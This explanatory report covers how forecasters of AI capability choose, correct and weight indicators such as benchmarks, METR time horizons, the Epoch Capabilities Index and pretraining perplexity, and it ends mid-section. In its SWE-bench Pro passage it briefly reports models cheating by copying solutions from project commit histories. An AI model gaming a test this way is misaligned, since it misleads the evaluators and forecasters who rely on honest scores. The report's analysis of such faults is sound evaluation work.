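# Selecting and weighting indicators in forecasts of AI capability progress

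## What goes into a forecast of AI capability

A forecast of AI capability predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will first be able to do a given thing. Governments, AI companies, investors and safety researchers use such forecasts to decide how soon they need new rules, data centres or safeguards. Nobody can measure capability directly, so forecasters work from indicators. An indicator is any measured series treated as evidence of capability, such as test scores, the length of the tasks a model can finish, or the revenue of companies that sell AI. These series often conflict, so a forecast depends a good deal on which ones the forecaster includes and how much weight each gets.

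### The parts of a forecast

A quantitative forecast has five parts: a target, one or more indicators, a trend, weights and a stated uncertainty. An update that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 has all of them, and its simplest version is short enough to work through by hand. (The project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress.)

The target is the event or quantity that the forecaster wants to predict. Here it is the arrival of an automated coder, which the project defines as an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered slowdown would leave the forecast untested rather than prove it wrong.

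The project's indicators are time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. The forecasters use a trend to project an indicator's future values from its past ones. In the simple version, they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially (they subtract one because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings of 5 months each, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

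The first of those three inputs matters a lot. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees gave answers that averaged 4, and a forecaster who starts from 4 gets 13 months instead of 21. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of software developers, and starting from 1.2 gives 33 months. Kokotajlo treats the survey average as too high and METR's estimate as too low. Employees of an AI company probably overestimate the help they get, and METR thinks its study underestimated the uplift because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

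Weights determine how much each indicator counts in the forecast. The AI Futures forecasters run their full model separately for uplift, time horizon and revenue, then combine the results, giving uplift the most weight. They do this mainly because they find it easier to estimate the uplift an automated coder would produce than the time horizon or revenue that would accompany it. They concede that time horizons are easier to measure.

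The last part of a forecast is its stated uncertainty, which has to cover more than the spread of the model's outputs because the model may be wrong. With one forecaster's inputs, the AI Futures model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for "unknown unknowns".

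### The kinds of indicator

The most familiar indicator is a score on a single benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. In WeirdML V2, for example, a model gets five attempts to submit working code without any external tools, according to *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A benchmark score measures only success on one kind of task under one set of rules. By 2018 language models had passed human scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025). Developers can also aim at the score itself. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes this practice, commonly called "benchmaxxing," as raising scores while the models lag at the ability the benchmark's makers wanted to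 measure.

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. METR records how long software developers take to do a set of programming tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks (The Indian Express, April 2026). It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that, at the 50% rate, GPT-4 (March 2023) managed tasks of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) tasks of about 3 hours. A time horizon measures how long a tidy, self-contained technical task can be before a model starts to fail at it, so it doesn't capture the messiness of ordinary work. According to Second Thoughts, METR's researchers rated their own tasks for messiness and the longer ones averaged 3.2 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper would score between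 9 and 15.

A composite index combines many components into one number per model or date. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks, as of June 2026, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty by comparing models that have been tested on several of them. The index measures general capability over a longer period than any one benchmark can cover, but a single number doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. The method works because benchmark scores correlate strongly, even across unrelated subjects. Why they correlate is an open question. Models may have some underlying general ability, or AI companies may simply make sure that every new model improves at everything.

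Training compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. It measures an input to capability and misses improvements in software, which are large. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need around six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. A forecaster who tracked only compute would see no progress in a year when software improved but compute stayed the same.

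Coding uplift measures the effect of AI on people's output, so it comes closer to what many people want to know. But it misses research work other than coding, and it is hard to estimate. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, developers thought AI tools made them about 20% faster, but the tools made them 19% slower. The Indian Express reports that METR's follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speedup of about 20%.

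Revenue is a result of AI capability, whereas compute is an input to it. Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, but it can also rise or fall for reasons other than capability. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, but warns that revenue also depends on profit margins and on the share of computing power that a company sets aside for serving customers.

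Expert surveys measure informed opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, asks a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how far AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Their expectations rose in the nine months to April and May 2026, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. Surveys don't provide new measurements of the systems themselves. The panelists have presumably seen the same benchmark charts as everyone else, so a forecaster who adds their opinion to those charts may be counting some of the evidence twice.

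### Saturation, noise and forecast error

Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. A standard model of test scores shows how this happens. In the version that Epoch AI uses to build indices, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1. Set a to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right 50% of the time, and one more unit of ability lifts that to 73%. But a model already 4 units above the difficulty succeeds 98.2% of the time, and one more unit lifts it only to 99.3%. Both models have improved by the same amount, yet the second gain is nearly invisible in the score.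 (The curve is just as flat at the bottom, so a benchmark that is far too hard is no help either.)

Time horizons have a similar limit. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. Lee reports that METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By August 2026, Epoch AI was describing the measure as saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

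Noise is movement in a reading that does not reflect a lasting change in what the indicator measures. A model may do better or worse than usual because of the particular questions in the test, the software around it, or luck. The ECI has a lot of noise. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, from June, at 162.5. The 90% interval for the newer model runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the 0.8-point gain could easily be noise. The best ECI score has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so that interval spans five or six months of progress. Noise is the main reason to fit a trend through many readings instead of trusting the latest one. It also makes surprising readings hard to interpret. The 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 were double the previous record, set two months earlier, and Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether this was an acceleration or a statistical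 artifact.

The usual measure for comparing forecasting methods is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. If the forecasts are index values of 150, 154 and 158 and the outcomes are 151, 152 and 161, the misses are 1, 2 and 3 points. Their squares are 1, 4 and 9, which average 4.67, so the RMSE is 2.16. Squaring makes large misses count for more, so misses of 0, 0 and 6 points have an RMSE of 3.46, even though they also average 2 points.

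RMSE is measured in the units of the indicator, so an error in ECI points can't be compared directly with an error in dollars of revenue. For indicators that grow exponentially, forecasters usually take logarithms first. Epoch AI uses the natural logarithm of time horizons, so an error of 0.69 means that the forecast was off by a factor of two, whether the horizon was ten minutes or ten hours.

### The same months on different indicators

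In November 2026, it became clear how much the choice of indicator matters. After examining research at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the scores of the company's models on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

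Two weeks later Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at records of real research tasks inside OpenAI. After making his own adjustments, he estimated that the company's AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time. He also found that the task length at that success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Either camp could cite OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of the same month, which found that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The share doubled in seven months, but the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks.

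A forecaster who uses the Anthropic index will expect an automated coder much sooner than one who uses the OpenAI task records, even if they agree about everything else.

### Short records, and where economics comes in

Such disputes are hard to settle by checking which indicators have forecast well, because AI has a very short track record. Epoch AI's ECI table begins in February 2023, and between September 2024 and June 2026 only 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) set a new record on it. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, which Epoch AI gives as one reason a change of pace there would be hard to detect. METR's time horizons go back to a 2019 model but include few measurements from the early years.

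Inflation forecasters have far more data than AI forecasters. A monthly price index yields 240 readings in twenty years, and economists have several decades of readings, along with dated professional forecasts that anyone can compare with what happened. They also face a similar problem. Their index combines many components, some of which (especially food and energy prices) fluctuate sharply from month to month, and they must decide how much weight to give the newest figure. Economics can therefore offer evidence on two questions that AI records are too short to answer: whether removing volatile components makes forecasts more accurate, and whether professional forecasters misuse recent readings.

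These answers may not carry over to AI. Leaving out energy prices can help a forecast only if jumps in those prices tend to reverse, and a jump in AI capability may well be permanent, since developers usually retain the knowledge behind a better model. The findings about professional forecasters carry over only if people who forecast AI respond to news roughly as economists do.

A forecaster first chooses which indicators to use and checks them against records of real work. The next steps are to weight the benchmarks within any composite index and to choose a way to combine forecasts that rest on different indicators. The forecaster then chooses the trend window, which is the span of dates whose data go into the trend, and decides whether to filter out volatile components or readings. When a new reading arrives, the forecaster decides how far to revise the forecast. The last step is to test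 the whole method on past data by making the forecasts it would have produced at earlier dates and comparing them with what happened.

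## Deciding which indicators to admit and which to exclude

There are far more benchmarks than any forecast can use. Epoch AI publishes its rules for picking the ECI's components, and most of these rules would suit any forecast that relies on benchmarks.

### Epoch AI's admission rules

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, according to its *FAQ*. Diversity matters because ten tests of school mathematics would count one skill ten times. Economic value keeps the index close to work that people would pay for. A saturated benchmark can't show which of the best models is stronger. Wide use matters because Epoch AI can't reliably estimate the difficulty of a test that only three models have taken.

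Epoch AI doesn't hold every benchmark to all four criteria. Its *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks in September 2026, up from 41 in June. Fourteen are older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and recent models have saturated most of them. Epoch AI includes them because a wider range of difficulty makes its estimates more precise. The models of 2023 would score close to zero on today's hardest tests, so an index that starts in 2023 needs some tests that those models could partly pass. The requirement that benchmarks be unsaturated therefore makes most sense when applied to the whole set, so that some benchmarks still separate the models at every level of ability.

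The list also includes METR's time horizons. A forecaster who treats the ECI and the time horizon as separate indicators partly counts the same measurements twice.

Epoch AI admits only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1. This excludes Elo-style ratings such as those of WebDev Arena, where people compare the outputs of two models and the winner takes rating points from the loser. These ratings have no maximum and depend on the opponents, so they don't fit the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses. The reason for the exclusion is purely technical, but it leaves out a large body of evidence about which outputs people prefer.

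Epoch AI then makes two corrections to the scores. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options gets about 25% right, so Epoch AI rescales the scores to put random guessing at zero. If the rescaling is linear, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60%. Epoch AI also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty, had errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% of those in Tier 4. Epoch AI therefore treats 57% as the highest possible score on Tiers 1 to 3, which turns a raw 40% into 40/57 ≈ 70%. This assumes that models never get credit for faulty problems, but on coding benchmarks they sometimes do.

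When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI takes the highest. This is reasonable for measuring a model's best performance, but it favours scores that are high by chance. If the settings were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the highest score would on average be too high by 0.56 standard deviations of that noise with two settings, and by 1.03 with four. Recent models tend to have more settings than models from 2023 did, so the rule may make recent progress look slightly faster than it was.

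Developers may also publish only their best scores. Epoch AI counters this by running its own tests for 13 of the 59 benchmarks and using outside leaderboards for another 32, which report results whether they are good or bad.

Finally, Epoch AI requires at least four scores per model, so that one odd result can't determine a model's place on the scale. By December 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* had a stricter rule, under which four of the scores must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after the corrections. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. A model whose only results are 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% on four old tests would pass the older rule, but its scores show only that it is well above the level of those tests. Its exact position would depend on the few questions it missed, some of which may be faulty.

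### Benchmarks that link old models to new ones

Measuring a trend over several years requires some benchmarks that both old and new models have been tested on. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, chose such benchmarks by a numerical rule. To measure how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality, Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. A benchmark could link the older models to the newer ones only if it had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and the later models' scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.10, which excludes saturated benchmarks. Ten benchmarks qualified.

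Anyone who applies this rule to the same data will get the same ten benchmarks, whereas two people could easily disagree about what counts as "economically valuable". But neither of Zhu's conditions tests whether a benchmark is sound, and the ten had problems. Developers had reported 40% of the scores on them, against 19% on the other benchmarks. Zhu also checked whether each benchmark worked the same way for models from different years, and six of the nine that Zhu could test did not. If models from one year do better on a benchmark than their other scores predict, they may have seen the questions in training. But models from different years also differ in other ways, so this result suggests a leak but doesn't prove it.

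When Zhu removed the six, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices changed more. With one treatment of measurement error, the estimate went from 59% a year to 32%. With the treatment Zhu had chosen in advance, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six benchmarks. But excluding them changed the distances between individual models, and with them the estimated relation between capability and price. A forecaster who wants to rank models can therefore accept some doubtful benchmarks, but one who converts index points into revenue or time horizons has to be much more selective, because the conversion depends on those distances.

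### Grounds for removal, and the SWE-bench cases

Four common reasons to remove a benchmark are saturation, contamination, faulty items and a change of version. Saturation is the simplest, but it only justifies ignoring the scores of models that have reached the ceiling. Earlier scores are still just as informative, and deleting the whole series loses them. Contamination occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's questions or answers, so its score partly measures memory.

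SWE-bench Verified had both faulty items and contamination. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a problem description and the code, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark was limiting the score.

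OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in 64 attempts. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests demanded details that the description left out. In one case the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Three experts had reviewed and passed each of the 500 problems when OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024, so even careful screening at the start can miss many faults.

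The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model was already at 80.9%. On the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, going from 74.9% to 80.9% takes 0.35 units of ability. With a ceiling of 83.6%, those scores are 89.6% and 96.8% of the maximum, and the same step takes 1.25 units. The ceiling could therefore explain most of the apparent slowdown.

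But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the faulty problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI does not estimate how many points this prior exposure added to any model's score, so a forecaster can't just subtract them.

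OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also added it to its public dashboard, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

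A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks partly because "broken" doesn't always mean impossible. It also covers tests that are too lenient, which the engineers gave as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and a model can sometimes guess what a vague description meant. Some models also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which is easier to reconcile with the scores. The correction that Epoch AI applies to FrontierMath would not work here, because treating all the broken tasks as impossible would set a ceiling of 70%, and dividing 80.3% by that ceiling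 gives a score above 100%.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that these changes affected 42% of all the problems, and that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same. As with Zhu's scale, the order of the models was much more robust than their scores.

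A benchmark can stay in an index even after its faults become public. Epoch AI once called the error rate of SWE-bench Verified "relatively low". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", yet it was still among the ECI's 59 components in September 2026. Keeping it is defensible because a flawed benchmark may still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but its weight then becomes important.

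### Linking one version of a benchmark to the next

A repaired benchmark is a different test, so a forecaster can't just append its scores to the old series. A benchmark can also change while its questions stay the same. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each FrontierMath problem, because models were increasingly hitting the old limit. Epoch AI then reran only some recent, high-scoring models, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Part of any gap between those models and the older ones may therefore come from the larger budget, although weaker models probably hit the old limit less often.

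The remedy is to run the same models on both versions and compare. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a preprint by a single author, does this for seven systems that METR had measured on two versions of its task suite, 1.0 and 1.1. Costa fits a straight line,

g(new score) = α + β · g(old score),

where g is a transformation of the score, here the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and growth rates stay the same. If β is larger than 1, the new version stretches the scale, so that the same models appear to improve faster.

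Costa finds a β of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. If horizons double every 7 months on the old suite, the same progress would show a doubling time of 7 / 1.206 ≈ 5.8 months on the new one. Over three years, horizons would grow about 35-fold on the old suite and about 74-fold on the new one, even though the models are the same. Comparing an old doubling time with a new one can therefore mislead unless both come from the same suite.

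Seven systems are very few, however, and the interval only just excludes 1. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa also treats the old horizons as if METR had measured them exactly. Independent errors in those measurements would tend to flatten the fitted line, so the true slope could be even steeper.

The choice of g also matters. Costa compares MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, on six shared models. The slope is 1.312 with raw percentages, which suggests a stretched scale. The stretch disappears with the logit transformation, which undoes the S-shaped curve and gives a slope of 0.976. Costa treats this pair only as a stress test because MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options.

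With so few shared systems, Costa could reliably detect a change of scale only if it was about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% change would take about 31 shared systems for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU pair, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing shared systems from across the whole range of ability can lower those numbers considerably. Rerunning only the newest and strongest models, as Epoch AI did in November 2025, saves money but gives a poor link.

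### Overlap and independence

A forecaster should also ask what a new indicator adds to the ones already admitted. To relate training compute to time horizons, Costa compiled data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, 35 with open weights and 27 with closed weights. Compute estimates exist for all the open systems but only 8 of the closed ones, while METR's horizons exist for 26 closed systems and no open ones. Only seven systems have both, so a forecaster who wants to predict time horizons from compute has seven data points, even though each indicator covers many more systems on its own. The gaps depend on what companies choose to disclose, so they aren't random. Every closed system from 2026 in the sample lacks a compute estimate.

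Costa also counts how many results come from each source. Of 71 quantitative results in the record, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. To express this concentration as a number of sources, Costa squares each source's share of the results, adds the squares and divides 1 by the sum. Four equal sources would give 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4. Here the sum is 0.542, nearly all of it from METR, so the 16 sources in the record are equivalent to 1.85 equal sources.

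That figure exaggerates the problem for the field. Costa chose the systems for a study of METR's horizons, so METR's results were certain to dominate, and the record covers only 12 benchmark versions. The 52 results are also probably two readings (the 50% and 80% horizons) for each of 26 systems. The choice of sample is a weaker explanation for the shortage of systems with both measurements, because companies haven't released some of the compute figures. Still, if METR's tasks have some peculiarity, all 52 results share it. An indicator from a second organisation, with its own tasks, would add more to a forecast than another twenty readings from the same suite.

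### Exclusions made after seeing the results

The reasons given so far for excluding an indicator are all good ones, but they can still bias a forecast if the forecaster applies them only to indicators with unexpected results. Suppose that five benchmarks all measure the same true progress of 10 points a year, but noise makes them show 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, which still average 10. A forecaster who expects fast progress doubts the two lowest figures, checks those benchmarks and finds faulty questions in both. Removing them raises the average to 12, though the three unchecked benchmarks may have just as many faults. Given how many faults auditors found in SWE-bench and FrontierMath, a forecaster who looks for a reason to drop a benchmark will usually find one.

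OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has a mild form of this bias. OpenAI reviewed only problems that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but would mostly miss tests that were too lenient, because models pass those. Correcting scores for the faults it found could therefore only raise them. The audit of SWE-bench Pro looked for both kinds of fault and found many lenient tests. An audit of randomly chosen problems avoids this bias and need not be large. If 16% of 500 problems are faulty, reviewing a random 100 will usually give an estimate within 7 percentage points of that figure.

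A rule written in advance guards against this bias because it applies equally to welcome and unwelcome results. For a set of benchmarks, it might specify the minimum number of scores, the spread below which a benchmark counts as saturated, the share of faulty items that leads to removal, and what happens to the old readings afterwards. Most forecasters have already seen the charts, so a rule they write today can't be fully independent of past data, but it still limits their discretion over new readings.

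Sometimes a rule fixed in advance turns out to be bad. Zhu's price data came from archived web pages for every month except August 2026, when it came from a live download. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 were missing in August, and nearly all of August's listings were new. Yet the 203 models with prices in both months showed a median change of zero, and the sharp fall in the index that month came from the change of source. Zhu's rule for such cases would have kept August in. Zhu excluded it after seeing the result, which lowered the estimated fall in prices from 52% a year to 40%.

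This was probably the right decision, but it is the kind of decision a rule is meant to prevent. It is acceptable because Zhu discloses the rule, the reason for breaking it, and the results with and without the exception, so readers who disagree can use the other number.

### Pretraining perplexity as a new candidate

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed an indicator that avoids several of these problems. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and later train it further to follow instructions and to reason. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should track how good the model is at prediction after the first stage. The measure is log-perplexity:

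L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token),

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means that it gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%). Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 (47%) began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He also wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they are better able to monitor their models.

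Perplexity doesn't depend on pass/fail tests, which can be faulty, and it doesn't saturate at a maximum score. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. That sample is therefore much less likely to leak than a public benchmark.

Perplexity also has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki concedes. It leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Time horizons grew enormously over the same years, and a forecaster who relied on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that growth.

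Comparisons between companies are difficult too, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, so that the −ln p terms sum to 200 for each. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while one that splits it into 200 has a log-perplexity of 1.00 and looks much worse. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves this, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested such a measure. Microsoft could report a comparable figure for its own model, 0.819, only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. OpenAI's own series may have the same problem. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change in OpenAI's tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

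Some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity should correspond to larger gains in ability, so extending a straight line through past values could mislead badly.

Pachocki matched capabilities to perplexity values after the models existed, and he says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. He did name the range of 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but he does not say which capabilities to expect there, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm his prediction. For now, perplexity is worth admitting as a measure of one developer's progress in pretraining, alongside indicators that cover what happens after pretraining.

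## Benchmark scores compared with records of real work

A benchmark with no leaks or faulty questions can still be a poor guide to what a forecaster wants to know. Someone forecasting when AI will do most AI research, for example, needs evidence that models with higher scores also get more research done. Statisticians use the term "predictive validity" for how well an indicator predicts a separate outcome that the forecaster cares about.

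### How to test predictive validity

The simplest test ranks several models on the indicator, ranks them again on the outcome, and correlates the two rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a coding benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by the share of real tasks they finish. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That looks strong, but with only five models a benchmark that had nothing to do with real work would still reach 0.8 or more one time in 15. Even with ten models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.95.

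Correlations across several years of models tend to overstate how closely benchmark scores track performance at real work. Newer models do better at almost everything, so any two measures that have risen since 2023 will correlate. A more demanding test is to compare models released around the same time and check whether those that do unusually well on the benchmark also do unusually well at the work.

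### What economic benchmarks add to a general score

Some benchmarks imitate paid work in the hope of getting closer to the outcome being forecast. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asks whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses. The most similar earlier study compared only ten models. Zhu started with the 6 July 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which had 548 configurations (each is one model at one level of thinking effort). Zhu then dropped benchmarks and configurations with too few scores, leaving 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks.

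Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic. GDPval tests professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work in a computer's command line, and two benchmarks from the τ-Bench family test conversational agents that use tools. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that have scores on all twelve. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis, and reports that two of the hypotheses failed.

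The structural test uses factor analysis to find a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. If the economic benchmarks measured a separate ability, they should form their own factor. Zhu counts a factor only if its eigenvalue (the amount of variation it accounts for, where each benchmark contributes 1) exceeds 95% of those from random data of the same size. The first factor's eigenvalue is 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79, and the second's is 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57, so only the first counts. The economic benchmarks also correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

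Release date explains about half the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the part of every score that release date predicts and ran the test again. The four economic benchmarks still formed no factor of their own. They did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to extract three factors, but none of the standard rules for choosing the number of factors supports that many.

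The predictive test hides one economic benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explains 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors computed from the same eleven explain 80.8%. This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. With scores in standard deviations, using the three factors instead of the average lowers the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

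The structural test detects only one general ability, while the predictive test detects some information beyond it. Both results can be right because a second factor has to account for a lot of variation to pass the structural test's threshold, especially with only 96 configurations, whereas a prediction only has to be slightly but consistently better. The three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, by a little more on average (0.048), so the extra information isn't specific to economic work.

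The predictive result reverses when Zhu uses methods based on decision trees, although those methods predicted the economic scores less accurately overall. The eleven predictors also always include the other three economic benchmarks, so the test can't show how well academic scores alone would predict economic ones.

A general index already contains most of the information in GDPval or Terminal-Bench, but it can't fully replace them because the typical error is still 0.47 standard deviations. Release date and model scale alone explain 46% of the variation in economic scores, so a good part of the index's success comes from the shared upward trend. Zhu's study compares benchmarks, including GDPval, only with other benchmarks, so it can't show whether any of them predicts what happens when people use AI at work.

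### Task records from OpenAI and Google

In 2026, OpenAI and Google began to publish how often AI agents succeed at tasks given to them by the companies' own staff. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that charts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

The 80% time horizon on METR's chart reached 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Forecasters have extended the chart to newer models with a rule of thumb that five more ECI points double the horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, applied this rule to Anthropic's in-house index and estimated that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. From the company records, however, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allows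 for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

By his calculation, the horizons projected from the ECI are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI, which implies projections of roughly 6 and 9 hours. He calculates a factor of over 100 for the original *AI 2027* scenario.

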